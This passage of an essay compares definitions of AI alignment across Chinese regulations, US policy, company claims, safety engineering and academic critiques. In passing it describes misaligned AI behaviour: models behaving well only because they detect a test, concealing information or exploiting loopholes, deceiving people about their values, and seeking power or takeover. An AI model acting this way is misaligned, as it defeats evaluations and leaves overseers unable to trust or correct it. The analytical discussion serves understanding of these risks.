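The deceitful chatbot is misaligned under all four texts' definitions, but the definitions differ on whether the obedient one is. Another weakness of the working definition is that a model meets it during a test even if it behaves well only because it has detected the test. The Singapore Consensus partly covers this problem under "robustness", which means that a system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar situations and when someone tries to make it fail.

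Safety engineers have a further objection to definitions based on intent. They distinguish a system requirement, which describes what a machine should do, from a safety requirement, which describes harm it must avoid. A robot lawnmower should cut grass to a certain height, and its blades must stop if a child lifts it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that developers who equate safety with a system doing what was intended can "abdicate safety". It concludes that alignment is not enough to make a system safe and should not count as a subset of safety. This is a strong argument against the working definition, but a weaker one against definitions that include human values, because those values include not injuring children.

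### Whose values?

China's rules for chatbots name the values that these services must uphold. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or interim measures for generative AI services, with the agreement of six other government bodies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, promotes ethnic hatred or spreads harmful falsehoods. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination when choosing training data and when designing and optimising models.

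The clause on socialist values doesn't use the Chinese term for value alignment, *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), but it specifies both what must conform and to what standard. It covers the content that a service generates and the conduct of the people who provide and use it. The standard is a set of political values and a list of prohibited material. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China. They therefore don't cover a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory, which is one of the cases that most worry people concerned about an AI takeover.

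Chinese officials address that danger in other documents, under names such as "loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports growing concern about it in a plan from the country's most influential AI standards body. The title of Wen Ping's 2026 commentary in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, *让技术永远成为人的工具*, means "Let technology always be a tool of people". Control and political values thus appear in separate Chinese texts, while English speakers often call both "alignment".

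The Chinese term is common among academics. Sun and Wang, in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, call value alignment the dominant approach to the ethical governance of AI. They define it as using technical means to keep AI consistent with human values. They worry about "reverse value alignment", in which values flow from machines to people. They describe three stages: the AI deceives people about its values, people hand over their authority to it, and its values colonise theirs.

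A researcher at the Chinese technology company Tencent wants to abandon the term. Wang Huanchao, in *value alignment is a pseudo concept*, makes three objections:

- Values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure, so engineers can't reduce them to a score. Wang takes this argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.
- Humanity is not a single subject, and nobody elected a few American companies to speak for it. Wang calls what they do "value ghostwriting".
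- Influence runs in both directions, because people who write with chatbots may absorb the chatbots' idea of good writing.

Wang proposes replacing alignment with deliberation, a continuing public discussion among everyone affected. Any document presented as representing human values would have to list its authors and explain how they settle conflicts.

These objections are strongest against companies that promise alignment with "human values" without saying whose. They are weaker against Christiano's definition, which doesn't mention human values. Deliberation also wouldn't solve the engineering problem. If a national assembly agreed on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, somebody would still have to train the chatbot to comply and check that it did.

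Americans disagree about whose values chatbots express. Jha and colleagues group complaints about "woke biases" with complaints that AI deepens inequality and oppression, under the ideal of social judiciousness. Both groups of critics think a chatbot can do exactly what its developer intends and still be misaligned with society, but they judge it by opposing standards. A third complaint is that companies impose values from the top down when the public should help choose them.

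In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking can be judged by checking a model's answers against facts, but judging neutrality requires a political standard, and someone has to decide what counts as neutral. A model could give accurate figures on immigration and still fail the neutrality test because of which figures it included.

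### What companies and journalists tell people

Since OpenAI first described a product as "more aligned" in 2022, other companies have made similar claims. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it called the model its most aligned yet. It based this partly on an automated audit for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking, encouragement of users' delusions, and compliance with harmful system prompts. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the business that deploys a model.)

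The claim covered several senses of "aligned" at once. Deception and power-seeking matter mainly to people who fear losing control of AI, while flattery and delusions are harms to users today. The last item counts obedience as a fault, so the chatbot that frightened borrowers would score badly even though it did what its owner intended. The audit did not primarily measure whether the model was accurate or treated ethnic groups equally, so a customer who took "most aligned" to mean "least likely to get a date wrong" would need other tests.

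Wang calls such work "alignment theatre", after "security theatre", the security expert Bruce Schneier's phrase for airport checks that reassure passengers without stopping terrorists. Wang thinks alignment reduces people's anxiety about AI rather than the risk, and wants companies to disclose their alignment budgets and computing power as they would for a product division. The essay's translator thought the criticism too harsh and believed that alignment researchers do real and important work. The InstructGPT experiments partly support the translator, since training did change how the model behaved. But they don't show that companies' public claims match the size of the improvement, and Wang's challenge is more useful on that point.

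A reader of Axios' 2022 story about InstructGPT would have concluded that aligning an AI means getting it to do what people ask. Public warnings from safety researchers leave a very different impression. Smart and colleagues report that the harms these researchers warn of range from unauthorised financial transactions to AI systems that take over power grids or kill most of humanity. They also say that many of the same people suggest aligned AI could bring a utopia in which nobody has to work.

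Other stories are about harm to individual users. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the journalists Hill and Freedman as a public case of a user who sought a chatbot's help with a pseudoscientific theory. Readers might reasonably want a more aligned chatbot, but the remedies could raise other concerns. A developer could give the model better access to facts so that it can contradict the user, but that might increase its situational awareness. Or a developer could train it to refuse such requests, which gives the company more power to override what users believe. People who fear that humans will gradually lose influence to AI and its developers might object to giving a company that power.

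Readers also encounter prominent scientists who dismiss the idea of an AI takeover. Jha and colleagues quote Yann LeCun calling such fears "ridiculously overblown" and Emily Bender calling them "nonsense". Someone who thinks of alignment as a single problem could ignore work on bias or flattery too because of these remarks, although LeCun and Bender were talking about takeover.

Writers also use "alignment" where "safety" would be more accurate. Wang writes that an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report their "alignment work". The order actually asked for information such as safety test results and how companies protected their models from theft, which they can do without aligning the models.

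CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes misalignment to policy readers as a spectrum. The more serious cases include models that conceal information or exploit a loophole to reach a goal. The most extreme case is a model with a lasting aim that is incompatible with human safety or control. According to the guide, studies have not shown that any deployed frontier model has such an aim. The spectrum helps readers see how serious a case is, which a label of "aligned" or "misaligned" does not. But it can also suggest that a model that cheats on a test is partway to having the aim of harming people, which doesn't follow.

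### What people understand

Surveys provide only indirect evidence about how people understand the word. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Only 47% said they knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well". They were less familiar with more specialised ideas, such as scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI whose work they can't easily judge.

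If fewer than half of these experts claim to know the problem well, most of the public probably wouldn't claim to. But the figure measures how familiar respondents think they are with the problem. Someone who thinks alignment means following instructions and someone who thinks it means preventing extinction could both answer "well".

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares the general public's views with those of practitioners, meaning academics and people in the AI industry, on topics ranging from economic and legal concerns to art and consciousness. One aim is to find out whether the two groups "are aligned in their perspectives on AI", which here means only that they agree. A gap between them could show that developers have different priorities from the people who use their products, but not that either group misunderstands "alignment".

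Claims that the word "alignment" confuses the public rest on argument and example. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they used no surveys, interviews or counts of papers, but argue that researchers need to separate the concepts before they can design a study of the disagreements behind them.
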